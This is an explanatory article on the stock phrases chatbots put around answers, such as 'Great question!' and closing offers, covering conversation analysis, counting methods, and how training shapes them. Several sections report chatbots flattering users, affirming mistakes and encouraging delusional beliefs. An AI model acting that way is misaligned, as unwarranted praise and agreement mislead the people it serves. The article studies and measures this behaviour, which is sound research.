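# Stock openers, affirmations and closing offers in chatbot replies

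## What are stock openers, affirmations and closing offers?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude often put set phrases before and after the substance of an answer, and these phrases stay much the same whatever the subject. Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg, and the chatbot replies: "Great question! A large egg straight from the fridge needs about eleven minutes in boiling water. I hope this helps! Would you like me to suggest some recipes that use boiled eggs?" The compliment at the start is a praise opener. The second sentence, which has 14 of the reply's 32 words, is the answer. "I hope this helps!" is a sign-off, a courtesy that needs no response, and the last sentence is a closing offer, which proposes more work.

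A stock frame is a phrase that chatbots reuse at the start or end of replies, whatever the content. The egg reply contains three types, and there are several more.

| Type | Typical wording | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Praise opener | "Great question!" | Compliments the user or the question |
| Compliance opener | "Certainly!", "Sure!" | Announces willingness to help |
| Agreement opener | "You're absolutely right!" | Affirms what the user said |
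| Sign-off | "I hope this helps" | Ends politely and asks for nothing |
| Closing offer | "Would you like me to...", "Let me know if..." | Proposes more work |
| Teaser ending | "Most people make one mistake with eggs. Want to know what it is?" | Hints at withheld information so that the user will ask for it |
| Follow-up question | "What are you cooking them for?" | Invites another turn after a complete answer |

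### Hard cases

The labels are easy to apply to the egg example but harder to apply to real conversations, because the same words can add information in one reply but not in another.

Questions at the end of a reply are the most common classification problem. If a user asks only how long to boil eggs, "Do you want the yolk runny or firm?" is a clarifying question, since the right number of minutes depends on the answer. "What are you cooking them for?" after a complete answer is a follow-up question, which the user can ignore without losing anything. A question's position is only a hint to its type, because a chatbot may sensibly give a provisional answer first and put its clarifying question last. A careless count would include that question among the follow-up questions.

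Praise can be tested in a similar way, by asking whether it would make sense in reply to anyone else. "Your substitution in the third line saves a page of algebra" passes because it identifies what was good about one student's proof. "Great question!" fits any conversation. It may be true, since some questions are very good, but a reader who sees it above every answer can't tell which ones. In a blog essay of May 2025, the academic Richard Coyne listed compliments that chatbots had given him, such as "That's a fascinating observation!", and noticed that they praised the work but not the person. He also thought a compliment could be useful before criticism, because conceding a point first can make a reader more willing to hear the objection that follows.

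Whether "Yes" is a stock opener depends on the question. If a user asks whether 91 is divisible by 7 and the chatbot replies "Yes, it is 7 times 13", the first word answers the question. If the user asks "Can you tell me the factors of 91?" and the chatbot replies "Yes! The factors are...", the chatbot is only saying that it will comply, and the word could be cut without loss. "You're absolutely right!" is harder to classify. It may be a useful concession when a user has pointed out a real error, but it is only a courtesy when the user's remark didn't call for a judgment. When the user has made a mistake, it is worse than a courtesy because it affirms the mistake.

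### When a phrase becomes a tic

Complaints about stock frames usually treat them as verbal tics. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of research and public discussion covering eight developers, defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression or pattern that is only weakly tied to what the exchange needs at that point. An observer can therefore call "Great question!" a tic only after seeing it repeated across comparable conversations, or many times within a long one.

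A phrase can be frequent and still be useful. A chatbot that answers fifty questions about income tax will write "taxable income" in most of its replies, and should. Wu and colleagues add that explicit transitions can clarify an argument, and that reassurance may fit when someone has disclosed something painful. They therefore want chatbot language compared with human language that has the same purpose and audience, because an encyclopedia article and a support conversation follow different norms. They ask whether stock framing helps the reader or appears regardless of the length and content of the task. The framing in the reply about the eleven-minute egg fails that test fairly clearly, though a closing offer after a forty-step plan for moving house might pass.

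This is one review's working definition, not a settled standard, and its second half requires a person to judge need. Two annotators could disagree about whether an offer of recipes is useful to someone boiling an egg. The definition does separate that judgment from incidence, the share of replies that contain a phrase at least once, which a program can count.

Sycophancy is a different fault, though it is often expressed in the same words. It means agreement, praise or validation that the facts or the quality of the work do not warrant. Wu and colleagues list its forms as unsupported agreement, disproportionate praise, unwarranted moral approval, and reversing an answer under pressure when the user has offered no new evidence. They also quote the definition in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the technical report Anthropic published with the model), which covers unprompted excessive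 praise, agreement or contrition. Contrition here includes grovelling apologies, which most definitions leave out.

Stock phrases and sycophancy can each occur without the other. A chatbot that tells a user, in fresh wording, that a ruinous business plan is sound is being sycophantic without using a stock phrase. A chatbot can also open with "Great question!", as it has many times before, and then correctly explain that the user's premise is false. Researchers can detect stock phrases by counting them, but to detect sycophancy they have to compare what the reply endorsed with what the situation warranted. They also don't all measure the same thing when they measure sycophancy. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work that found five separate ways of measuring it.

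### What such phrases do between people

People were using phrases like these to frame their talk long before chatbots, and they still do so constantly. Conversation analysis, the close study of recorded everyday talk, explains fairly precisely why they do it at the end of a conversation.

Conversations are hard to end because they have no natural stopping point, according to *Opening up Closings* (Schegloff and Sacks, 1973). Each time one speaker finishes, somebody is due to speak next, and that rule can repeat forever. Nor can a speaker end the conversation by falling silent, because the other person will treat the silence as part of it and look for a reason, such as anger or pique. Paired goodbyes solve part of the problem. Two are needed because the first proposes stopping and the second shows that the other person understood the proposal and accepts it.

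A sudden goodbye may shut out something the other person still meant to bring up. Speakers therefore first offer what Schegloff and Sacks call a possible pre-closing, a "Well..." or an "O.K." with falling intonation that fills a whole turn and adds nothing. The speaker has passed, and the other person can then raise a new subject or pass too with another "O.K.", which begins the closing. Some pre-closings appeal to the other person's interests, as when someone who has received a phone call remarks that it must be costing the caller a lot of money. "I gotta go" is blunter and doesn't invite more talk, though it can't prevent it.

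"Let me know if you need anything else" resembles a possible pre-closing in that it adds nothing on the topic and gives the other party a free turn. The two differ in how often they occur. Speakers use a pre-closing where a topic has visibly finished, and in one two-person conversation with an 85-page transcript, Schegloff and Sacks found the first one on page 20. A chatbot that ends every reply with a closing offer makes one even when the user is plainly in the middle of something.

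The best experimental evidence on whether the wording of a closing offer matters comes from medicine. Patients often come to a doctor with more than one concern and leave without mentioning some of them. In *Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care*, Heritage, Robinson and colleagues (2007) studied 20 family physicians in Los Angeles County and a town in Pennsylvania, and 224 patients who had come about an acute condition. Each physician first saw four patients as usual. The researchers then randomly assigned each physician to ask one of two questions after the patient had described the main complaint: "Is there anything else you want to address in the visit today?" or the same question with "something" in place of "anything". Patients had listed their concerns on a form before the visit, so the researchers could check which ones were missed.

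Asking about "something else" eliminated 78% of the unmet concerns relative to the ordinary visits. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between asking about "anything else" and the ordinary visits, and neither question made visits longer. *Changing one word in a question from the doctor can dramatically reduce patients' unmet concerns*, a summary of the trial for a general medical readership, reports that among patients with more than one concern, 90% said yes to "something" and 53% to "anything". Heritage suggests that because "any" belongs with negative sentences ("I don't have any pain"), it signals that the doctor expects a no.

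This result has not held up everywhere. Leydon, Stuart, Heritage and colleagues ran a similar trial in England with 21 general practitioners and 320 patients, described in *Findings from a feasibility study to improve GP elicitation of patient concerns*. Whether doctors said "any" or "some" made no apparent difference to the number of concerns patients raised. The trial had little room to detect a difference, because only nine of the 252 patients with usable answers on this point reported leaving without raising everything they had planned to. The English doctors also asked about "some other concerns", a slightly different phrase from the one used in the earlier trial. Leydon and colleagues suggest that when the doctor asks may matter more than which word they use.

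Other work also suggests that a question's position affects how people take it. In Robinson and Heritage's *Renewing a social action in US primary care*, the same question drew a yes-or-no answer more than 80% of the time in one position and less than 20% in another, where it renewed an earlier "What can I do for you?" and patients went on to say what they wanted. Stuart, Leydon and colleagues (2018), in *The elicitation and management of multiple health concerns in GP consultations*, report earlier findings that patients who hear "Anything else?" near the end of an appointment take it as a move to finish. A chatbot's closing offer also comes at the end, but trials in doctors' offices can't show whether readers take it the same way.

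Some call centres have made stock phrases compulsory. For *Styling the worker*, Cameron (2000) collected material on seven British call centres, including training manuals and the checklists supervisors used to grade calls. One directory assistance company required its operators to use "salutations" such as "thank you" and "just searching for you" at fixed points, so that customers would have the same experience on every call, according to its manual. The operators had 32 seconds to complete a standard enquiry. Supervisors could listen in unannounced, and where a centre used a script, they checked that operators kept to the wording. Some of the workers told Cameron that they served the customer in theory but put the supervisor's requirements first in practice, because the supervisor's verdict affected them more directly.

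According to The Open University's *The language of call centres and why it can "offend the ears"*, the sociolinguist Anna Kristina Hultgren found that agents at a Scottish call centre had to finish every call by asking whether there was anything else they could help with, even though the best answer was "no", which let them end the call. Hultgren's *'Building Rapport' with Customers across the World* found that companies prescribed the same rapport-building style to workers in Denmark, Britain, Hong Kong and the Philippines, whatever language they spoke. Danish workers followed it markedly less than British workers did, which Hultgren attributed to different politeness norms.

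### An assistant that kept asking

Chat assistants had this habit before language models wrote their replies. *Is there anything else I can help you with?* (Huang, Lasecki and colleagues, 2016) describes the first month of Chorus, an assistant that people could message through Google Hangouts from May 2016. Paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, proposed replies and voted on one another's proposals, and Chorus sent the user any reply that won enough votes. That month, 59 users held 320 sessions, which averaged a little under eleven minutes.

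The workers had trouble telling when a conversation was over. Each judged this differently, so near the end a user might get "Anything else I can help you with?" several times from what looked like a single assistant. One user asked what to eat after dental surgery. The workers suggested ice cream and asked whether there was anything else. The user asked if cold pumpkin congee was all right, and the workers said yes and asked again. When the user wrote, "Maybe not now.. Why keep asking?", the workers replied that they were just wondering whether the user had any more inquiries.

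The question was useful the first time but irritating when repeated. The workers also had reasons to ask it. Their instructions were to stay until the conversation ended, and they earned points towards a bonus for contributing and even for waiting. A session stayed open until two of them had submitted the task or a time limit ran out. In another session, a user said they had no more questions. The workers asked if the user was sure, then offered a choice between typing EXIT to leave and CATS for funny cat jokes, and the user typed CATS.

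A fully automated assistant has much less need to ask. Huang and colleagues note that people on chat platforms commonly end a conversation by just not replying, and that a user's silence is generally harmless to a system such as Siri. No person is waiting for a reply or will be offended by the silence, so the problem that Schegloff and Sacks found at the end of human conversations hardly arises. Chatbots have still kept the phrases that people use to solve it.

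### How developers shape a chatbot's wording

Those phrases come from training, which developers carry out in stages. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first have the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and adjust its internal settings to reduce the errors. The model can then continue almost any document in almost any style, but it does not dependably answer questions. Developers next train it on example answers, written by people or by other models, and it learns to reply in the same style, including the greetings and farewells. In the next stage, preference training, raters compare replies to the same request and choose the better one. As in Cameron's call centres, the person grading the words is not the customer who receives them. The raters usually judge a reply as a whole,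 including its opener and closing offer. A reward model learns to score replies by predicting the raters' choices, and further training moves the chatbot towards replies that score well. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train on the comparisons directly, and some have an AI system do the rating.

Retraining a model is slow and expensive. Developers can change its replies more quickly through the system prompt, a set of instructions they place before a conversation, usually where the user can't see it. The model processes these instructions with the user's message each time it replies, so an added line such as "do not begin by praising the question" can take effect in the next conversation. The line doesn't always work, because training has given the model habits that can override it. It also applies only in products whose system prompt includes it. A company that builds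 its own product on the same model generally writes its own system prompt, so the model may open with "Certainly!" in one application and go straight to the answer in another.

A model specification is a document, written for the public as well as for engineers, in which a developer sets out how its models should behave, from refusing dangerous requests to tone. OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Outsiders can use the published document to compare a chatbot's replies with what the developer said it wanted. But a sentence against flattery in the specification does not affect the chatbot's replies until the developer applies it in the example answers, the grading of replies or the system prompt.

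## How often do chatbots use them, and how is that counted?

Wu and colleagues propose two measures for checking whether a developer has made stock phrases rarer. Incidence is the share of replies that contain a phrase at least once. Unwarranted incidence is the share of replies in which annotators judge at least one use of the phrase unnecessary or inappropriate. Both measures apply to one model, one language and one kind of task at a time. Wu and colleagues collected no replies of their own, so their review reports no rates.

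### A worked example

Suppose a researcher collects 2,000 replies from one chatbot, and a program finds that 300 of them open with praise. Annotators then read those 300 alongside the users' messages and judge the praise unwarranted in 240.

- Incidence: 300 / 2,000 = 15%
- Unwarranted incidence: 240 / 2,000 = 12%

Both figures use all 2,000 replies as the denominator. Dividing 240 by 300 instead gives 80%, the share of praise openers that the annotators judged unwarranted. That figure doesn't measure how often users meet unwarranted praise, though it sounds more alarming. A chatbot that praised five questions in 2,000, four of them without cause, would also have a share of 80%, but only 0.2% of its replies would contain unwarranted praise.

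Another 2,000 replies from the same chatbot would give slightly different results. For a simple random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the proportion and n is the number of replies. With p = 0.15 and n = 2,000, the margin is about 1.6 percentage points, so the true incidence plausibly lies between 13.4% and 16.6%. For the 12% figure, the margin is about 1.4 points.

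That formula treats every reply as independent, but replies from the same conversation usually aren't. Wu and colleagues therefore want researchers to account for how replies are grouped into conversations. If the 2,000 replies came from 200 conversations of ten replies each, with a correlation of 0.2 between replies in the same conversation, the variance would be 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large. The margin of error on the 15% would grow from 1.6 points to about 2.6.

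The margin also leaves out the program's own mistakes. A search for "great question" misses "What a thoughtful thing to ask!" and wrongly counts "The great question for Victorian geologists was the age of the Earth." If a researcher reads a sample of the hits and finds that 90% are real, they can cut a count of 300 to about 270. But they can't learn from the hits how many praise openers the program missed. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) matched lists of word patterns against several hundred thousand chatbot replies. They could adjust for false hits, but they could not calculate the true prevalence without knowing how many cases they had missed.

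### Why counts per thousand words mislead

Linguists often report how many times a phrase occurs per thousand or per million words. For openers this can produce a change where there was none. Suppose the developer in the example makes replies half as long and changes nothing else:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Average length | 400 words | 200 words |
| Total words | 800,000 | 400,000 |
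| Replies that open with praise | 300 | 300 |
| Incidence | 15% | 15% |
| Praise openers per thousand words | 0.375 | 0.75 |

A reply has one opening however long it is, so it makes sense to count openers per reply. A rate per thousand words also depends on the length of the replies. If a chatbot's replies become half as long, the rate doubles, even though a user is as likely as before to see "Great question!" above an answer. A developer could also halve the rate by doubling the length of its chatbot's replies.

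A rate per word makes sense for phrases that can appear anywhere in a text, because a longer text has more room for them. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), a comparison of generated and human prose in English and Czech, reports that "testament to", a phrase ChatGPT users know well, occurs only 7 times per million words in its English reference corpus. In the generated Czech, "ať už jde o" ("whether it is about") occurs 178 times per million words in text from GPT-4 Turbo and 144 times in text from a DeepSeek model. These Czech figures are among the few counts outside English, but they concern prose style. Converting them into a share of replies would require knowing how long the texts were and how often the phrase repeats within one.

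### "Yes" and "no" in shared conversations

In November 2025, *The Washington Post* analysed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations that the Internet Archive had preserved. According to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Has Problems Saying No*, the newspaper found about 17,500 replies that began with words such as "yes" or "correct", roughly ten times as many as began with "no" or "wrong".

The comparison doesn't include the total number of replies, so it doesn't give the share that opened this way. If each of the 47,000 conversations had at least one reply, that share was at most 37% (17,500 of 47,000). The true figure must be lower, because many conversations have more than one reply. With an average of five replies per conversation, it would be about 7%, and with ten, about 4%.

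Whether ten to one is too lopsided depends on what people asked. People who type "Can I freeze cooked rice?" mostly suspect that the answer is yes, and they are right. To show that ChatGPT agreed too readily, an analyst would have to establish how many of the questions should have been answered no. The count also misses agreement expressed in other words. In Gizmodo's most striking example, a user asked about Alphabet, the film *Monsters, Inc.* and a "global domination plan". ChatGPT went along with the idea and explained the film as a coded disclosure by a corporate New World Order, but the quoted passage contains neither "yes" nor "correct".

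### First words and typical phrases

Openers differ enough between models to help identify which one wrote a reply. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to five 2024 models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 replies from each model, using 10,000 to train a classifier to identify the model and the other 1,000 to test it. Given the whole reply, the classifier was right 97.1% of the time. Given only the first token, it was right about half the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

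Sun and colleagues trained a simpler classifier on single words and word pairs to find which phrases distinguished the models. "Certainly", "such as" and "overall" distinguished GPT-4o. Phrases such as "according to" and "based on" distinguished Claude, because it tended to begin by referring to the text in the prompt. Compliance openers were therefore a habit of one company's model more than of chatbots in general, at least that year.

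This method finds phrases that distinguish one model from the others, which are not necessarily common phrases. If all five models had opened 40% of their replies with "Great question!", the phrase would not have appeared on any list, because it would not have helped tell the models apart. But a phrase that one model used in 3% of its replies and the others never used could rank near the top.

*Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) compares word pairs across 145,090 texts from five open models. GLM-4-32B stands out for "beautifully captures", "resonates deeply" and "incredibly innovative", which the paper calls effusive affirmation. Gemma-4-31B stands out for "you're just" and "stop trying", nearly the opposite style. But some of the differences come partly from the topics the models wrote about. For example, gpt-oss-20b's typical phrases include "merkle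 root" and "audit trail".

Many current models work through the problem in a reasoning trace before they reply, and the openers of these traces are even more uniform. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), "Okay" opens 82.5% of 148,607 traces and "Alright" another 6.2%. If traces were mixed in with the replies, a program that counted "Okay" as a compliance opener would report a very high rate. This can easily happen with public data such as *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 142,808 conversations gathered from shared links, which includes the traces along with the answers. Wu and colleagues therefore want traces and replies counted separately, and they cite a Chinese forum thread where openers in DeepSeek-R1's visible reasoning were tracked separately.

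### Questions and offers at the end

Closing offers are harder to count than openers, since a program has to work out what a question is for. Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Question Curious?*, sorted the questions in four public collections. Two, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, are large logs of people talking to chatbots. The others were ShareGPT and OASST1, in which people wrote the assistant's side. The researchers excluded question marks that belonged to role-play, quizzes and interview templates, then had a language model, GPT-5 mini, classify the rest. Human annotators agreed with the model 87% of the time on whether something was a real question to the user.

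Between 17% and 28% of the questions invited the user to explore a subject, for instance by asking what else might explain a result. Most of the rest served the task or kept the exchange going. In WildChat, two of the largest categories were clarifying questions, which ask for information needed to do the task, and what Borah and colleagues call engagement maintenance. They illustrate engagement maintenance with the closing offer "Would you like me to continue?"

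Those percentages are shares of questions, not of replies. If a chatbot asked one question in every hundred replies, and it was always an offer to continue, such offers would make up 100% of its questions but appear in only 1% of its replies. The study therefore shows that closing offers make up a large share of the questions chatbots ask, but not how many replies end with one.

Counting question marks is not a reliable way to count closing offers, because many persuasive questions are arguments rather than offers. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a persuasion experiment in Mandarin in which the chatbot adapted to users' physiological signals in one condition but not the other. On average, 67.9% of its replies per conversation contained a question mark when it adapted and 91.9% when it did not. One reply, for example, asked why AI-generated art should not be valued equally if it too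 can move people.

Sign-offs also need their own counting rule. The coding guide in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) classes "Let me know if I can do anything" as an offer of assistance, because it proposes the speaker's own involvement, and "I hope this helps" as emotional expression. A study that counted both as closing phrases would get a higher count but wouldn't distinguish courtesies from offers to do more work.

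The way researchers prepare a log can distort the count of closing offers in particular. Biswas and Lin studied how users react to chatbot answers, so they kept only replies that a user had answered, 489,283 in all from ShareChat and WildChat. This normally excludes the last reply in a conversation, because the user doesn't answer it. Their WildChat portion has 177,692 replies from 53,160 conversations. If each of those conversations ended with one more reply that the user left unanswered, the method discarded about 23% of their replies, in addition to every conversation that consisted of a single question and answer. The method therefore removes closing offers that users ignore by leaving, while keeping those they take up.

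### Praise that annotators judged excessive

The closest thing to a measured rate of unwarranted use covers praise anywhere in a reply, not only at the start. For *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) gave models statements from invented users with different levels of expected ability. Two of the researchers judged whether the praise in 1,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was warranted. Context could reverse the verdict, so "Great job" was fine for a five-year-old who had solved a simple sum, but "Great work!" was excessive for an engineer who had done the same.

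They found excessive praise in 17.0% of GPT-5.4's replies and 18.6% of Claude's. Those averages conceal very large differences between tasks:

| Task | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Economics questions | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| Chemistry questions | 1.0% | 5.7% |
| Empty statements that sound profound | 26.2% | 25.0% |
| Moral reasoning | 49.6% | 29.6% |

An overall rate therefore depends on the mix of tasks the researchers chose. GPT-5.4's rate of excessive praise was 1.0% on the chemistry questions and 49.6% on the moral reasoning. If 95% of its work resembled the first and 5% the second, about 3.4% of its replies would contain excessive praise, a fifth of the published average.

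The study also shows how much the two measures can differ. In a larger set of replies that a language model scored, GPT-5.4 praised the user in 55% to 60% of replies on mathematics, chemistry and economics, depending on the user's expected ability. That count includes mild acknowledgments such as "That's correct." The human annotators found excessive praise in at most 2.8% of its replies in any of these subjects. Most of the praise the language model counted was ordinary feedback on an answer, so incidence alone would exaggerate how much GPT-5.4 flatters users.

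Vennemeyer and colleagues report how well annotators agreed on which praise was excessive using Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The two researchers reached 0.742 with each other. Two American schoolteachers, each with more than 30 years of experience and no training in the study's method, reached 0.581 with each other and averaged 0.454 with the researchers. People evidently recognise excessive praise, but they set different thresholds for it, and a different pair of annotators could have changed the 17.0% figure by several points.

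The researchers also built an automatic score from their annotations and ran it on four models. It flagged 15.1% of replies from GPT-5.4, 12.0% from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 29.0% from Qwen3 30B and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. Claude's rate is lower than GPT-5.4's here but slightly higher in the human count, so the order of those two is uncertain. The other two models have much higher rates, but small changes in the prompt also matter. When the researchers added "What do you think?" to the user's statement, Qwen's rate rose from 20.4% to 37.7%.

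### Where the replies came from

Some researchers choose prompts that are likely to provoke the behaviour they are studying. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models, among them GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, for unsolicited praise and eight other behaviours that may foster attachment or prolong use. Across all the models, 54% of the checks for flattery found it. The researchers had searched 1.4 million English prompts from WildChat for casual messages that had drawn an objectionable reply, and rewritten others to make such a reply more likely. They ran a check on a message only if at least one of three older models had already failed it. A test like this can show which models flatter less under provocation, but the 54% doesn't measure how often chatbots flatter people in ordinary use.

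A sample can be just as skewed when nobody designed it to be. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines conversations from people caught up in delusional spirals, in which chatbots encourage grandiose or false beliefs. The chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages, telling one user that an idea was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". That rate is unlikely to hold in ordinary conversations, such as requests for recipes.

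Shared chats fall somewhere between these extremes, but it is hard to say where. People choose which conversations to publish, perhaps because an answer was useful or absurd. Gizmodo notes that about 10% of the conversations in the *Post*'s collection involved emotions, whereas OpenAI had put the figure at under 3% of messages. Some of the gap may come from counting conversations in one case and messages in the other. But OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* also describes everyday use as mostly practical guidance, information and writing, with self-expression a niche use. Excessive praise is much more common in discussions of morals than of chemistry, so a modest surplus of personal conversations could raise a count considerably.

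A rate can also mislead when a study doesn't name the model versions. Suppose 60% of the replies in a log came from an older model that opened 30% of its replies with praise, and 40% came from a newer one that did so in 5%. The overall rate would be 20%, which matches neither model. A label such as "ChatGPT" can cover many versions, and according to Gizmodo, the *Post*'s chats probably predate OpenAI's efforts to reduce sycophancy. Even an exact name may not identify the model. Wu and colleagues report that on 25 September 2026 Xiaomi replaced the model behind its MiMo-V2.6-Pro service and kept the name. They ask researchers to record the time of collection as well as the model, the interface and any system instructions.

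The same model can produce different counts in different apps because system prompts affect how it replies. WildChat's users reached OpenAI's models through a chatbot service that researchers had set up, while ShareChat's conversations come from the companies' own products. If an app's system prompt forbids opening praise, a count from that app can understate how often the same model praises elsewhere. Apps can also insert progress updates and other text, which a log may record as if the model had written it.

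Wu and colleagues warn that English phrase lists transfer poorly to Chinese, where researchers must first decide how to divide a sentence into words. That decision changes any rate per thousand words, though not the number of replies. Literal translation also doesn't reliably identify stock phrases, so Wu and colleagues want annotators who know both the language and the task. Their search found Chinese complaints about repetition, excessive length and formulaic contrasts, but these don't show how often the habits occur, because there is no total number of replies to compare them with.

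## Why does training make these phrases so common?

The most likely explanation is that chatbots learn these phrases from example answers, and preference training then makes some of them far more frequent. The evidence for the first step is fairly good. For the second, researchers have measured several of the preferences it would require, but mostly for other features of style, such as lists, cheerfulness or particular words.

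### Example answers already contain them

A base model, which has learned only to predict text, becomes an assistant by learning to predict example answers token by token, so it learns their openers in the same way as their facts. If 30% of the examples begin with "Sure!", and nothing in the prompts indicates which ones, the model minimizes its prediction error by giving "Sure!" a probability of about 30%.

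Many of these examples come from other chatbots. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the open model Olmo 3 Instruct was trained on about 2.2 million examples from several sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. An old OpenAI model's stock phrases can therefore appear in another developer's new model, even if no rater liked them. The copying is evidently incomplete, since "certainly" still distinguished GPT-4o from four rivals in Sun and colleagues' comparison.

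Fine-tuning on examples doesn't seem to exaggerate habits by itself. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models could be more uniform or more varied than the text they were meant to match, depending on the model and the dataset, and that fine-tuning could correct either fault. If a model trained only on examples opens most replies with "Certainly!", the first thing to check is how many of the examples open that way.

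Later training doesn't reliably remove habits that a model learns from example answers. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracks such habits through the later stages of Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage. Some habits grew stronger and others weaker, in ways the researchers could not predict, but they generally did not disappear.

Training on example answers almost certainly makes these phrases more common, but it is unclear by how much. Measuring the effect would require counting stock phrases in the example answers and again in the finished model's replies. Outsiders can do this for open models, but not for ChatGPT or Claude, whose example answers are not public.

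### Fine-tuning changes mostly stylistic words

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin, Ravichander and colleagues looked for the words that fine-tuning changes. They had a tuned model write a reply, always taking its most probable next token. At each position, they gave the base model the same text so far and checked how highly it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen. If the base model also ranked that token first, fine-tuning had not changed the choice.

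Lin and colleagues compared three pairs of base and chat models, each with about 7 billion parameters. Over 1,000 prompts, the base version of Llama 2 ranked 77.7% of the chat version's tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. Across all three pairs, the researchers put the share of tokens ranked below the top three at 5% to 7%. These tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "Hello", "glad", the "Of" in "Of course", the "Great" in "Great question", and words that encouraged the user to ask more. In a reply about a dog breed, the base model already ranked "Chihuahua" first, along with most of the facts about the animal's size. It could also give the answer fluently once the researchers had started the reply with "Thank you for asking! The".

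Two of the three tuned models were trained only on example answers, and their replies differed from the base model's in much the same way as the third's. A model can therefore acquire an assistant's manner without preference training. The percentages are weaker evidence of how much fine-tuning matters, because some tokens matter more than others. A single "cannot" near the start can turn an answer into a refusal, but it counts as one token in several hundred.

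Later work has mostly supported the finding. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the "branching factor", roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. Fine-tuning cut it by a factor of two to five overall. The researchers then had a base model, Llama-3-70B, write replies, with a smaller fine-tuned model supplying one word whenever the base model gave no word a high probability. Most of the supplied words came early in the reply, and the base model's branching factor dropped after them. The researchers infer that fine-tuning mainly steers a model towards words such as "Sure", which lead into predictable text that the base model could already write.

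Models differ in which training stage narrows their output more. On a story-writing task, training on example answers cut the branching factor of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 by 42.3%, and preference training cut it by 20.5%. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the cuts were 14.9% and 25.6%, respectively.

Fine-tuning also changes the substance of replies. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) examined four open models and found that training after the base stage made all of them agree more with opinions the user had stated. In one model, preference training more than doubled the effect.

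### Do reward models favour praise?

If reward models give higher scores to replies with stock frames, preference training will make the frames more common. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features that might earn undeserved points: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness, and agreement with the user, which the paper calls sycophancy. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to each of 100 questions to produce two versions, one with more of the feature and one with less. Three people, four reward models and three general-purpose language models judged each pair.

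Their example of the agreement feature contains several stock phrases. The plain answer to a question about exercise is that research has shown multiple health benefits. The other version begins "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" and then calls the question insightful.

| Feature | Reward models chose the version with more of it | People chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
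| Lists | 89.5% | About as often |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often |
| Agreement and praise | Slightly less often than people | About 50% |

Across the five features, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs. The common complaint that reward models favor things people dislike holds for length, jargon and vagueness, but not for agreement and praise. People picked the agreeable version about half the time, and the reward models picked it slightly less often. Although their choices differed from people's on 40.6% of these pairs, the models gave flattering wording no advantage on average.

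The language models acting as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the agreeable version roughly 75% to 85% of the time. A developer who uses an AI system to rate replies could therefore be rewarding praise that human raters would be indifferent to. This is the study's most direct evidence that the choice of rater could make stock praise more common. But the agreeable answers flattered the user throughout, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the opener. Also, all the questions for this feature expressed an opinion, for example that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, which invites agreement more than a request for a recipe does.

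Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct the reward models. They took pairs of answers from the reward models' training data in which neither answer had the feature, added it to the answer that had lost, and trained the reward models further on the new pairs. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. But for agreement and praise, disagreement with people rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The researchers attribute this to overcorrection, since the reward models had already chosen the agreeable version less often than people did. The increase may also be noise, because with only 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the change ran from a fall of 11 points to a rise of almost 19.

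### Raters prefer familiar text

People tend to like wording that is familiar and easy to process. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether this tendency affects the ratings used in preference training. They took 6,874 pairs of answers with matching correctness scores from HelpSteer, a public collection of human ratings. They measured how typical each answer was by the probability a base model assigned to its words.

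Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. An increase of one standard deviation in relative typicality multiplied an answer's odds of being rated more helpful by 1.42 to 1.47, depending on the base model. In four other preference datasets, raters preferred the more probable answer 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. One of these datasets used GPT-4's ratings, so the bias isn't confined to human raters.

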